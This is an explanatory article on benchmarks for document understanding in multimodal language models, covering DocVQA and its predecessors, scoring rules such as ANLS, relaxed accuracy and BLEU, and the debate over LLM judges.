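# Benchmarks for document understanding in multimodal language models, from DocVQA to graded multi-task suites

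## What a document-understanding benchmark is made of

Document understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with invoices, forms, reports, scientific papers and other files in which tables, pictures and page layout carry meaning along with the words. *Deep Learning based Visually Rich Document Content Understanding* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2024) traces its methods from handwritten rules for particular templates, which experts had to rewrite after even minor changes, to neural networks that learn from large collections of pages. A benchmark in this field is a fixed, shared test made up of documents, questions or tasks about them, reference answers, and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Most systems now tested this way are multimodal language models, which are large language models that accept images as well as text.

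### Why a page is harder than plain text

On a form, the position of words conveys much of what grammar conveys in a sentence. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), which introduced a widely used benchmark of scanned business pages, reproduces a voucher with the labels "Mailing Address" and "Extension Number" side by side on one line. Below them are "Sr. VP/GC" and "(910) 741-0673". A person can find the extension number by looking straight down from its label. A program that reads the words line by line, from left to right, reaches "Sr. VP/GC" directly after "Extension Number" and needs some other way to rule out a job title as the answer.

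Mathew and colleagues asked two models the question. BERT, a language model that received only the page's words as one long string, found the right number, perhaps because it looks like a telephone number. M4C, a model built to read text in photographs, answered "963.12".

The result was reversed on a page with a small medical table. The correct answer to a question about the underlined heading just above the table was "Indications for implantation". M4C gave this answer, but BERT answered "total aneurism". This is probably because the flattened string places "Total", the last word of the table's header row, immediately before "Aneurism", the first word of the row below, and omits the underline. Flattening loses the layout, which is the arrangement of text, tables, headings and figures on a page. It can also lose tick boxes, separator lines, colours and highlighting.

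### Two ways to read a page

Many benchmarks supply each page as a document image (a scan, a photograph, a screenshot or a rendered PDF) rather than as machine-readable text. The traditional way to extract the text is a pipeline built around optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes the usual steps: one model finds the blocks on the page, simple rules crop and straighten them, and further models recognise what each block contains. A language model then receives the recognised text, sometimes with coordinates or the image itself, and answers the question.

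Errors in each step carry over to the next, a weakness that *Docopilot* (2025) lists along with long processing times. Mathew and colleagues measured how much this can limit accuracy. They joined the output of a commercial OCR program into one string per page, and that string contained the reference answer for only about 77 per cent of their test questions. A model that could only copy from the string could have answered at most that share exactly right, however well it reasoned.

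The other solution is to give the picture to the model directly. *Docopilot* credits Donut with being the first modern system to work without an OCR engine. *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains how a multimodal language model does this. An encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a connector maps those features into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then uses them and the question to generate an answer piece by piece. Reading is still difficult without the separate OCR step. Small print requires high-resolution images, and *A Survey on MLLM-based Visually Rich Document Understanding* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these produce very long inputs, which designers then have to compress.

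Neither image input nor OCR text is best for every model. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models the same business documents as images only, OCR text only, and both. They scored the extracted fields with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.8 from images, 74.1 from OCR text and 75.6 from both. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 50.1, 70.1 and 71.5. Across all the errors the team analysed, image-only input did best, with more misread text but less confusion about what each field should contain.

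The documents and OCR engine in that study are internal to the software company SAP, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, and newer models have since replaced both of the models tested. Still, Claude 3 Opus's score changed by 20 points when only the form of the input changed, so comparing two scores on a document benchmark requires knowing what input each model received.

More input does not always help, either. *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (2025) found that adding plain OCR text to the page images lowered accuracy on a benchmark of long documents from 0.389 to 0.370, while adding text that preserved the structure of tables and graphs raised it. Whether direct reading is enough is even less settled for scripts that are scarce in training data, and *Do MLLMs Really Understand Low-Resource Khmer Documents?* (2026) treats it as an open question.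 Pipelines are therefore still widely used.

### The four parts, and what happens when one changes

The medical table can serve as a benchmark with a single question. Its row for aneurism lists 1 woven implant, 7 knitted, 6 velours and a total of 14. The document is a scan of this table, the question is "How many implants for aneurism were there in total?", the reference answer is "14", and the scoring rule gives one point for exactly that string. A model earns the point by finding the cell with the total and copying it.

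Erasing the "Total" column from the scan would force the model to add three numbers, so the score would measure arithmetic as well as reading, even though the question, the answer and the rule stay the same. If the column is kept but the question is changed to "Were there more than ten?", a model that guesses at random will earn the point half the time.

Scores also depend on the reference answers and the scoring rule. For the original question, a model that writes "fourteen" gets no credit unless the list of accepted answers includes that word. Adding it raises the score without changing the model's ability. To see the effect of the scoring rule, suppose the question is about the heading and the model misreads one of the 28 characters in "Indications for implantation". An exact-match rule gives 0, while a rule based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions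 and substitutions that turns one string into another, can give about 0.96.

The wording of the instructions is also part of the task. When Shen and colleagues clarified their field descriptions and tightened the format instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on image input rose from 76.8 to 78.9 on the same documents.

The erased column also illustrates the distinction between extractive and abstractive questions, which applies throughout the field. While "14" is on the page, the question is extractive, because a model can copy the answer word for word. An abstractive question requires the model to compose an answer in new words, such as a sentence explaining what the table records. A sum falls between the two, since the model has nothing to copy but only one value is correct.

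Benchmark makers usually divide their material into a training split for models to learn from, a validation split for adjustments during development, and a test split for the final score. Developers trained older models on the training split before testing them. They often test multimodal language models zero-shot, which means without training or examples for the specific task. A zero-shot score of 80 therefore means something different from a score of 80 after training on tens of thousands of similar questions, even on the same test split. It is also hard to be sure that a model's training data did not include material from a public test. Fu and colleagues list this problem, called data contamination, among the matters that need special care.

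### The tests that came before

Most of these conventions are older than DocVQA. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer had to be a stretch of text from the paragraph the question was about. They noted that such answers are easier to evaluate than free writing. They put 80 per cent of the articles in the training split and 10 per cent in each of the other two, so no test paragraph came from an article that a model had seen in training. They also removed all images, figures and tables, which are most of what distinguishes a page from plain text.

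SQuAD became an early case of saturation, where leading models score so close to the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates them. The best model in the original paper reached an F1 of 51.0 per cent, against 86.8 for people. Within months *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a harder test of the same kind, reported a score of 77.8 for the strongest published model, and by 2020 Mathew and colleagues were reporting that models had overtaken people. However, the gap between models and people depends on who measures human performance and how. *NewsQA* gives two figures for human readers on SQuAD, 90.5 from SQuAD's creators and 80.7 by a different method.

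Tests on text in photographs arrived in 2019. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, started from the needs of blind people. Up to 21 per cent of the questions blind people ask about their surroundings involve reading, such as reading the temperature on an oven. The resulting dataset, TextVQA, has 45,336 questions on 28,408 photographs. The question writers were told that answers could be inferred or paraphrased rather than copied. The best model in the paper scored 27.63 per cent on the test split, and people scored 86.79 per cent.

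In *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019) were stricter, requiring the answers to all 31,791 questions in their dataset, ST-VQA, to appear in the image. Because a model might pick the right word but misspell it, they introduced ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity), which gives partial credit to answers spelled almost like the reference. They also tested whether one reference answer per question is enough by collecting ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. The majority agreed with the original answer in 84.1 per cent of cases, so a model that answered as most people do could still have lost credit on roughly one question in six.

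Photographs of this kind contain little text. Mathew and colleagues found that they average at most 13 words per image, compared with about 183 per DocVQA page. Book covers are slightly closer to documents, and Mishra, Shekhar and colleagues used 207,572 of them in *OCR-VQA*. They filled question templates with the title, author, genre, year or edition from existing records and had people rephrase some of the templates, which produced about a million questions with little manual work. Their best model answered 48.3 per cent of all questions correctly and 58.2 per cent of yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

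Separate benchmarks for charts show most clearly how the choice of test split affects the meaning of a score. *FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) used 15 templates to generate more than a million yes/no questions about computer-drawn charts. It had equal numbers of each answer so that a model could not gain by always saying yes. The paper's strongest model scored 76.52 per cent when the test charts followed the colour scheme of the training charts, but 72.40 per cent when the combinations of colour and chart type were new, so part of its skill evidently depended on familiar colours.

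In *DVQA*, Kafle, Price and colleagues (2018) made the same point with words. They drew 300,000 bar charts, generated 3,487,194 questions about them, and made two test splits. The labels on the bars come from the same 1,000 nouns as in training in the "familiar" split, and from 500 words that the training charts never contained in the "novel" split. Many models of the time chose their answers from a fixed list compiled in training, here 1,076 entries long, so they could not name an unfamiliar label however clearly the chart printed it. A high score on the familiar split therefore did not show that a model could read the labels. *ChartQA* (2022) later objected that these chart collections lacked questions in people's own words about real-world charts.

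DocVQA paired real pages with human questions in 2020. In 2021, VisualMRC and InfographicVQA added answers that a model has to compose or calculate. ChartQA paired real charts with human questions in 2022, and DUDE added multi-page documents from many fields in 2023. In 2024, MMLongBench-Doc raised the average length to 47.5 pages, while other benchmarks tested the conversion of whole pages into structured text or combined many tasks in one suite. GDI-Bench graded questions by difficulty in 2025. In 2026, BRIDGE linked answers in long documents to their supporting evidence, and DocVQA 2026 covered eight kinds of document in a single test.

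## How answers are scored

The benchmarks that followed DocVQA use several scoring rules, and the same answer can earn full marks under one and none under another. The rules differ mainly in whether they allow for misspellings, slightly wrong numbers or changes of wording. Allowing for harmless errors usually means that some serious ones are accepted too.

### Exact match and ANLS

Exact match gives one point for an answer identical to one of the reference answers and zero for any other answer. Mathew and colleagues report the percentage of exact matches as "accuracy". One of their example pages is a letter with the ZIP code 80202. A model that reads it as 80302 scores 0, which is appropriate because 80202 is in Denver and 80302 is in Boulder.

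To compute ANLS, the partial-credit score of Biten and colleagues, take the edit distance between the model's answer and the reference, and divide it by the length of the longer string. The result, *d*, runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings that need as many edits as the longer one has characters. The score for the question is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - d & \text{if } d < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } d \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

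If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Biten and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.5 because they reasoned that a model that gets half the answer wrong has picked the wrong text, whereas a smaller error suggests that it misread the right text.

The misread ZIP code has one wrong character out of five, so *d* is 0.2 and the wrong answer scores 0.8. Answering "south" instead of "north" scores 0.6. ANLS scores an answer that is close in spelling as if it were close in meaning, which is usually fair for names but often wrong for numbers and dates.

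Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, collected cases where this scoring fails badly. For a question about which age group uses social media most, the reference answer was "18-29 year olds". The wrong answer "18-24 year olds" scores 0.93, while the correct "18-29 group" scores 0.53. For a meeting on "thursday 22 october", the wrong date "saturday 24 october" scores 0.74, while "thursday", which is incomplete but true, scores 0. The paper also lists a score of 0.5 for "26" against a reference of "12", but this is an error. Turning one into the other takes two edits, so the formula gives 0.

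Wordy answers also lose points. When the reference is "august 1, 1983", the sentence "The date of the letter is August 1, 1983." scores 0, because the extra words make up more than half of it. "August 1983", which omits the day, scores almost 0.8. This mattered little when models copied short strings from the page, but current models tend to answer in sentences. The survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) describes one remedy, partial normalised Levenshtein similarity, which compares the reference only with the best-matching stretch of the answer. The full sentence about the letter would then score 1.

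A cruder remedy, used by the text-recognition benchmark OCRBench, is to accept any output that contains the reference answer. This can mark wrong answers as correct. Mathew and colleagues note, in a different context, that "2", the most common answer in DocVQA, also occurs inside "2020". *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of memory in multimodal models, notes that a model can also mention the right string while reasoning and then give a different answer.

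Other extensions adjust the scoring to the kind of answer. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) adapted ANLS to questions the document does not answer, where the correct response is to say so, and used a version that also handles lists. Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed SMuDGE, which keeps ANLS-style similarity for text but requires numbers to match, apart from differences of scale such as thousands versus millions. SMuDGE also checks where on the page the answer appears. When three researchers compared pairs of answers that ANLS and SMuDGE ranked in opposite orders, they agreed with SMuDGE in most cases on all three benchmarks tested. Because the comparison included only pairs on which the metrics disagreed, it does not measure how often ANLS ranks answers wrongly overall.

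Mathew and colleagues made ANLS their main score because no OCR is perfect. Their best model had an ANLS of 0.665 and an exact-match accuracy of 55.77 per cent. ANLS is higher because it gives partial credit for near matches, but the averages don't show whether the errors were misspelled names or wrong amounts. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) still scores DocVQA with ANLS, but cautions that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more exact answers.

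### Relaxed accuracy for charts

A person looking at a bar with no number printed on it can only estimate its height, so exact match would be unreasonable. Chart benchmarks generally use relaxed accuracy instead. If *t* is the reference number and *p* the model's answer, the answer is correct when

$$\frac{|p - t|}{|t|} \le 0.05$$

According to *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025), the original ChartQA rule requires answers in words to match the reference exactly. The formula for numerical answers divides by the reference value, so it fails when that value is zero. *Keep Images in Sight* requires an exact match in that case.

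The best-known fault of the 5 per cent tolerance concerns years. If the answer is 2010 and a model gives 2015, the relative error is 5/2010, or about 0.25 per cent, and the answer passes. So would any year from 1910 to 2110. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, therefore requires an exact match for years, as well as for multiple-choice and fact-checking questions, and scores other text with ANLS. *EvoChart* (2024) is stricter. It labels every question in advance, allows the 5 per cent tolerance only where the reader has to estimate a value, and requires an exact answer where the number is printed on the chart.

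The tolerance also grows with the correct value. On an axis from 0 to 100, a reading that is 2 too high passes for a bar at 80 but fails for a bar at 10, even though the error is the same size on the page. Similarly, a count that is one too high passes when the correct answer is 20 but fails when it is 10.

The 5 per cent tolerance is mostly a convention. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists nine earlier chart papers that use it. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) measured how well people estimate unlabelled values, found their estimates consistently accurate to within 2 per cent, and set its tolerance there. By that standard, 5 per cent is generous. The choice of tolerance may affect absolute scores more than rankings. When *ChartAgent* tried six tolerances from 0.1 to 15 per cent, accuracy rose with the tolerance, but the paper's own system stayed first throughout.

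### Overlap scores for composed answers

When a model has to write a sentence, it can word a correct answer in many ways. The older scoring method, borrowed from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning, counts the words that the answer shares with a reference.

BLEU looks at runs of consecutive words. For each length *n* from one to four, *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the answer's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference, with no extra credit for repeating a run more often than the reference does. BLEU-4 combines the four shares:

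$$\text{BLEU-4} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU's brevity penalty, *B*, is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference. It then falls below 1, to stop a model from gaining by writing only a few safe words. *CHAOS* (2025), a test of how well models handle degraded charts, uses BLEU-4 to score chart descriptions.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*) when precision and recall are weighted equally.

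BLEU and ROUGE-L can score a false answer far above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Sales in the northern region rose by ten per cent". A model that writes "fell" instead of "rose" has nine of ten words right. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, which gives a BLEU-4 of 0.66, and its ROUGE-L is 0.9. A second model correctly writes "The northern region sold a tenth more". It shares only "the northern region" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.35 and its BLEU-4, without smoothing, is 0.

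CIDEr weights each run of words by how rare it is across the benchmark's references, so that "northern region" counts for more than "in the". It then measures how closely the weighted runs of the answer and each reference point in the same direction:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(r_j)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert \, \lVert g_n(r_j)\rVert}$$

Here *c* is the answer, *r<sub>j</sub>* is one of *m* references, and *g<sub>n</sub>* is the list of weights for runs of *n* words. The final score is the average over *n* from one to four. The weights depend on the whole collection, so one answer and its reference are not enough to compute a CIDEr score. Common implementations also scale up the result, so published scores above 100 are normal. The weighting reduces the credit for filler but does not address answers that confuse "rose" with "fell".

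Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that overlap scores also penalize small reading errors heavily, because they treat "app1e", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, as a different word from "apple". BERTScore, which *Scaling Beyond Context* describes as a step beyond word overlap, compares numerical representations of the words in context, so a paraphrase can earn credit.

### Edit distance for whole pages

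Parsing benchmarks, which test how well a model converts a page into structured text, often report the normalised edit distance. This is the *d* from the ANLS formula, without the subtraction or cut-off, so lower is better. On the parsing benchmark OmniDocBench, *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports distances of 0.129 for English documents and 0.209 for Chinese ones with its own OCR model.

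A lower normalized edit distance does not always mean a more useful transcription. On a page of 2,000 characters, 20 misread letters give a distance of 0.01. One wrong digit in an invoice total gives only 0.0005, though it may be the only error that matters to the reader. If a model transcribes every character correctly but puts two columns in the wrong order, the distance will be large.

### The DocVQA 2026 rule

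*ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule meant to be strict about numbers and lenient about spelling. In their own test runs, the organisers prompted models to reason step by step and then write the answer after the tag "FINAL ANSWER:". The prompt also specifies the answer format: dates written as 2024-01-01, standard abbreviations for units, no commas in thousands, and "Unknown" for unanswerable questions.

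The scoring program extracts the text after the tag and first applies strict tests. A quantity is correct if its number and unit match the reference answer, a date if it is the same calendar day, and a version number such as 1.2.3 if it is identical. If none of these tests succeeds, the program converts the extracted text and the reference answer to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and computes their similarity. The answer gets full credit if the similarity is above 0.9 and none otherwise.

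| Reference | Model's answer | Exact match | ANLS | DocVQA 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80202 | 80302 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| north | south | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| color | colour | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Indications for implantation | Indications for implantatien | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 18-29 year olds | 18-24 year olds | 0 | 0.93 | 1 |

The higher threshold rejects the wrong ZIP code but still accepts the wrong age group. It also rejects a British spelling unless the annotators have listed it as a variant. Incorrect long numbers may be accepted too. If the published description is taken literally, a quantity that fails the strict test goes on to the similarity test, where "1350000000 USD" would be accepted for "1250000000 USD" with a similarity of 0.93.

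If the program cannot find a valid final answer, the model scores 0 for that question, however well it read the page. The score therefore measures instruction following as well as document understanding. Llabrés and colleagues defend this as realistic, since software that relies on a model's output needs it in a predictable form. That is reasonable for an invoice-processing system, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because the model may have misread the map or reached its output limit before writing the tag.

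### Extracting a short answer first

*MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of long documents, lets each model answer freely to avoid testing instruction following. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reduces the response to a short answer and labels it as a string, an integer, a decimal number or a list. GPT-4o writes "Not answerable" if the model concluded that the document lacks the answer, and "Fail to answer" if the model only reported that it could not read the pages.

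The program scores the result by fixed rules. Integers and strings such as telephone numbers, dates and web addresses must match exactly. Decimals may be off by 1 per cent, and other text is scored with ANLS, using the 0.5 cut-off. A list with the wrong number of items scores 0. Otherwise the program sorts both lists, compares them item by item and takes the lowest score. If the reference is London, Paris and Rome, the answer "London, Paris, Rame" gets 0.75, the score of its worst item. *ChartQAPro* averages the item scores instead and would give 0.92.

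The benchmark reports an F1 score alongside average accuracy, to balance answerable and unanswerable questions. Recall is the credit earned on answerable questions divided by the number of those questions, and precision is the same credit divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer. If a model attempts all 100 questions in a set of 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable ones, and gets 40 right, its recall is 0.5, its precision is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44. If it had declined the 20 unanswerable questions, its F1 would have been 0.5 and its accuracy would have risen from 40 to 60 per cent.

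To check the procedure, Ma and colleagues graded 100 responses from each of two models by hand. The automatic grades differed from theirs on 6 responses from GPT-4o and 4 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Extraction caused 6 of the 10 errors, and the scoring rules caused the other 4. The protocol was still in use in August 2026, when *AWM* (2026) applied it to a system that takes notes while reading long documents.

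### The dispute over LLM judges

Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, argues for replacing the fixed scoring rules with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. Under the old rules, Zhang writes, "1,358,000" does not match "1358000", and "-60.3%" does not match "60.3% decrease". Six questions could not be scored because their reference answers did not fit the declared format. For ordinary text, though, Zhang's claim that the old metric measures "string identity" is too strong. One of the examples compares "Operating Activities" with "Operations activities", and under the published ANLS rule that difference would lower the score by about a tenth of a point.

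Zhang's judge receives the question, the reference answer, the expected format and the model's full response. It does not receive the document, so it cannot misread a page and overrule the reference. The scoring allows different wording, units or list order, but not a different value, a missing item or a list of guesses that includes the right one. The judge model and its settings stay fixed. For longer answers, *M-Longdoc* (2024) instead gives several judges the page containing the information needed for the answer, and averages their scores from 1 to 5 to reduce the bias of any single model.

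Llabrés and colleagues reject judges for DocVQA 2026 on three grounds. Running a large proprietary model over every answer costs money, which shuts out some researchers. It makes results harder to reproduce. And judges make errors that bias the score. To see how, suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will appear to score 86.5, and one that is right 20 per cent of the time will appear to score 27. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two acceptance rates and *q* is the observed score, the true accuracy is

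$$\frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

This correction requires a set of human-graded answers for estimating *a* and *b*, which is the extra calibration data the organisers object to.

Judges agree closely with people where researchers have checked. Researchers often report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa helps guard against misleadingly high raw agreement. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with people 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

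On questions about scientific diagrams, the judge in *Diagram-MMU* (2026) matched the majority of three graduate students on 97.5 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.937. The students agreed with one another at 0.915 on a related measure. *MMLongCite* (2025) found a kappa of up to 0.94 for correctness on long multimodal inputs. The judge in *MemLens* agreed with a human consensus on 93.6 per cent of 484 items, but it was too lenient on answers of one to three words, and *MemLens* had to correct for this. Such leniency is relevant to document benchmarks because DocVQA answers average 2.17 words. Zhang gives no agreement figure for the judge in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*.

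These rates are close to the 94 and 96 per cent that Ma and colleagues measured for extraction followed by rules, so the evidence does not show that either method is more accurate. The type of answer is probably a better basis for choosing between them. Llabrés and colleagues can do without a judge because they wrote their questions to have exact, unambiguous answers. A benchmark that requires explanations cannot, and the "rose" and "fell" example suggests that word overlap is a poor substitute for a judge.

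Some of the objections also apply to extraction, since it too depends on a proprietary model. Changing the scoring method can change the results considerably. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) used a locally run judge and reported F1 on MMLongBench-Doc, and it attributes most of the gap between its scores and the official ones to those two choices. Zhang warns that the new judge gives the same system higher scores, and that these are not comparable with the old ones.

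## DocVQA: copying answers from scanned business pages

DocVQA has 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images, and the answers are short pieces of text copied from the page. When Mathew and colleagues introduced it in 2020, their best model got just over half of the test questions exactly right. Leading models now score about as well as people.

### Choosing the pages and writing the questions

The pages come from the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, which holds documents from the tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industries. Mathew and colleagues picked pages by hand from 6,071 documents. The pages date from 1900 to 2018, with most from between 1960 and 2000, and include typed, printed and handwritten text. The team preferred pages with tables, forms, lists or figures over plain prose.

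DocVQA also favours clean images. Most of the library's scans were converted to pure black and white, which damaged their quality. The team used as few of these as it could, so that poor images would not decide the results, and took many pages from food and nutrition collections, which had more scans in grey or colour. DocVQA's pages are therefore easier to read than the library's scans as a whole.

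Remote workers wrote up to ten questions per page and entered the answers verbatim, adding alternatives where a question had more than one right answer. Other workers then answered the same questions without seeing the first answers. They also labelled each question by type and flagged ambiguous or badly worded questions, and the team dropped those they flagged. If none of the second worker's answers exactly matched one of the first worker's, the researchers reviewed the question and corrected, accepted or discarded it. Many of the annotators were women freelancers whom the team found through a start-up network in Kerala, India, according to DocVQA's website, *Document Visual Question Answering*.

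Requiring answers to be copied verbatim from the page makes them easy to score, but it limits what workers can ask. For example, they can't ask whether a company's costs were rising too fast unless the page states the answer. Most questions begin with "What is the" and ask for a date, title, total, amount or name.

The workers used nine type labels, and a question can have more than one.

| Type | What the answer depends on | Example |
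|---|---|---|
| Form | A label and its value | The extension number on a voucher |
| Table/list | A table or list | The average sucrose percentage for one nitrogen level |
| Layout | Position or page structure | The words inside a logo at the bottom of the page |
| Running text | Sentences or paragraphs | What to do if a request needs warehousing |
| Handwritten | Handwriting | The date next to a manager's approval |
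| Figure | A plot or diagram | The highest value on a horizontal axis |
| Photograph | A photograph | The name of the person in a portrait |
| Yes/no | A choice between yes and no | Whether a form has "Yes" ticked for an existing item |
| Other | Anything else | |

DocVQA divides its material at random into 39,463 training, 5,349 validation and 5,188 test questions. The test pages therefore come from the same archive as the training pages and often resemble them.

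### The first results

To measure human performance, volunteers at the researchers' institution answered every test question. The models fell far short of them.

| System | ANLS | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.981 | 94.36 |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD and DocVQA | 0.665 | 55.77 |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD only | 0.475 | 38.26 |
| M4C, best version | 0.391 | 24.81 |
| M4C, original version | 0.306 | 18.75 |
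| LoRRA, original version | 0.112 | 7.63 |
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 0.017 | 0.89 |

BERT used only OCR text, while M4C and LoRRA also used visual features. LoRRA, an older model for questions about photographs, could copy only one OCR word per answer, a severe handicap because the average answer is about two words long.

Human exact-match accuracy is lower than one might expect for a copying task, partly because people misread and mistype answers. One volunteer entered "dr. william j. darry" for a passenger named Darby, which fails exact match but scores 0.95 under ANLS, the partial-credit metric. A model can therefore outscore people on exact match just by copying more accurately.

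### How much the questions needed vision

Mathew and colleagues also calculated that a model choosing only from the 4,341 answers that occur more than once in the training data could get at most 33.78 per cent of test questions right. A good model therefore had to take most answers from the page.

A model that copied complete words from the OCR text could answer at most 77.0 per cent of the questions correctly. The limit rises to 87.0 per cent if the answer may also appear inside a longer word, but some of the extra matches are accidental, such as the answer "2" inside "2020".

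Neither figure is an exact count of the questions that text alone can answer. Whole-word matching would miss "14" if the OCR program attached a full stop to it, and would accept a "2" that was only the page number. The missing 23 per cent includes questions with ordinary printed answers that the OCR program garbled. On one memo, the program broke the date "1/7/77" into pieces, and M4C answered "1 7 77". The model had found the right place on the page, but its answer scored 0 for exact match and 0.67 under ANLS.

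For roughly three-quarters of the questions, the answer was in the text given to BERT, which only had to select it. BERT scored 55.77 per cent, about 72 per cent of the maximum it could have reached by copying. Flattening a page into text also preserves some of its layout, because a row label in a table usually stays close to the values beside it. In one such table, BERT correctly found a cost of $35,864.

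The experiment compared a strong language model with weak vision, so BERT's lead doesn't show how much images and layout matter. BERT had trained on a great deal of ordinary text and on SQuAD's questions, and even the version that had never trained on DocVQA beat the best M4C by more than 13 points. M4C's visual components were poorly suited to the task. One was a detector for objects in photographs, which finds little on an invoice, and removing it slightly improved the score. Letting M4C consider 500 OCR words instead of 50 helped much more.

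People did about equally well on all question types, while the models were noticeably worse on figures, photographs and handwriting. When asked for the position above "vice chairman" in an organisation chart, both BERT and M4C answered "legal counsel" instead of "chairman". Even correct answers could be lucky. One page lists eight meetings of an audit committee, with a strength of 6 at the first and 5 at the last. Both models answered 6 for both the first and the last meeting.

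A much later test suggests that few DocVQA questions need the picture once software has captured the page's structure as text. In *DocVQA Benchmark*, Khare and Jagadeesan converted the validation pages with a document parser sold by their company, LandingAI, and a language model then answered the questions without seeing any images. It got 95.36 per cent exactly right from plain structured text, and 99.16 per cent with coordinates for each item and a revised prompt. Of the 45 questions the model still got wrong, the company classed only 9 as being about spatial layout.

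The parser still needed vision to produce that text from the page. The result also calls for caution because the vendor was testing its own product, and its post names the wrong institutions as DocVQA's creators. The team changed the prompt and the input together, so the gain does not measure the value of coordinates. It also left out 18 questions whose reference answers it considered doubtful. Counting all 18 as wrong would lower the result to 98.8 per cent.

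### From 0.665 to about 98 per cent

Progress was fast from the start. *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (Mathew, Tito and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a competition that ran from March to May of that year. Nine teams entered the single-page task. The winner, from the Chinese company Ping An, scored 0.85, ten points ahead of the runner-up.

General-purpose models later passed 0.90. *WildDoc* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on the original DocVQA, given as ANLS multiplied by 100, including 91.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 95.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.9 for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro. In 2026 Llabrés and colleagues, who run the official competitions, put the state of the art at about 98, level with the human score of 98.1. By then they had evaluated more than 20,000 submitted methods across the DocVQA series.

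Newer models no longer score reliably higher than older ones. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) lists scores of 94.5, 95.3 and 95.2 for three generations of small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Small differences near the top mean little in any case, because for a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, the choice of 5,188 test questions alone creates a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

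Some recent scores have much wider margins of error. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a sample of 200 DocVQA questions, where it scored 95.5. That sample size gives a margin of about 3 points, so the result does not show that GPT-5.4 is worse than the models scoring 98.

A score of 98 is good evidence that a model can find and copy a short answer from a legible page. Every DocVQA question has an answer on its page, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would invent one when the page had none. It also doesn't require a model to combine information from several pages. Llabrés and colleagues cite DocVQA's emphasis on extracting text from one spot as a reason for building a successor, DocVQA 2026.

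### What the remaining errors contain

Many answers that still lose points are acceptable. Ye and colleagues had a language model compare the answers that the official scoring had marked wrong with the reference answers, without giving it the pages. They then checked 570 of the model's decisions across six benchmarks against human judgement and found that 97.6 per cent of the answers it had accepted were acceptable.

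On DocVQA, the judge accepted as correct between 19 and 46 per cent of the answers from four open models that had been marked wrong. GPT-5.4 had nine answers marked wrong in its sample of 200, and the judge accepted seven, which raised the model's score from 95.5 to 99.0. In one typical case, the reference answer was "May 3, 2006", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had added the weekday and the time of the meeting.

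These corrections can only raise a score, because the team did not check the answers the official rule had accepted. ANLS gives substantial credit to some wrong numbers, so a full audit would probably also remove some points.

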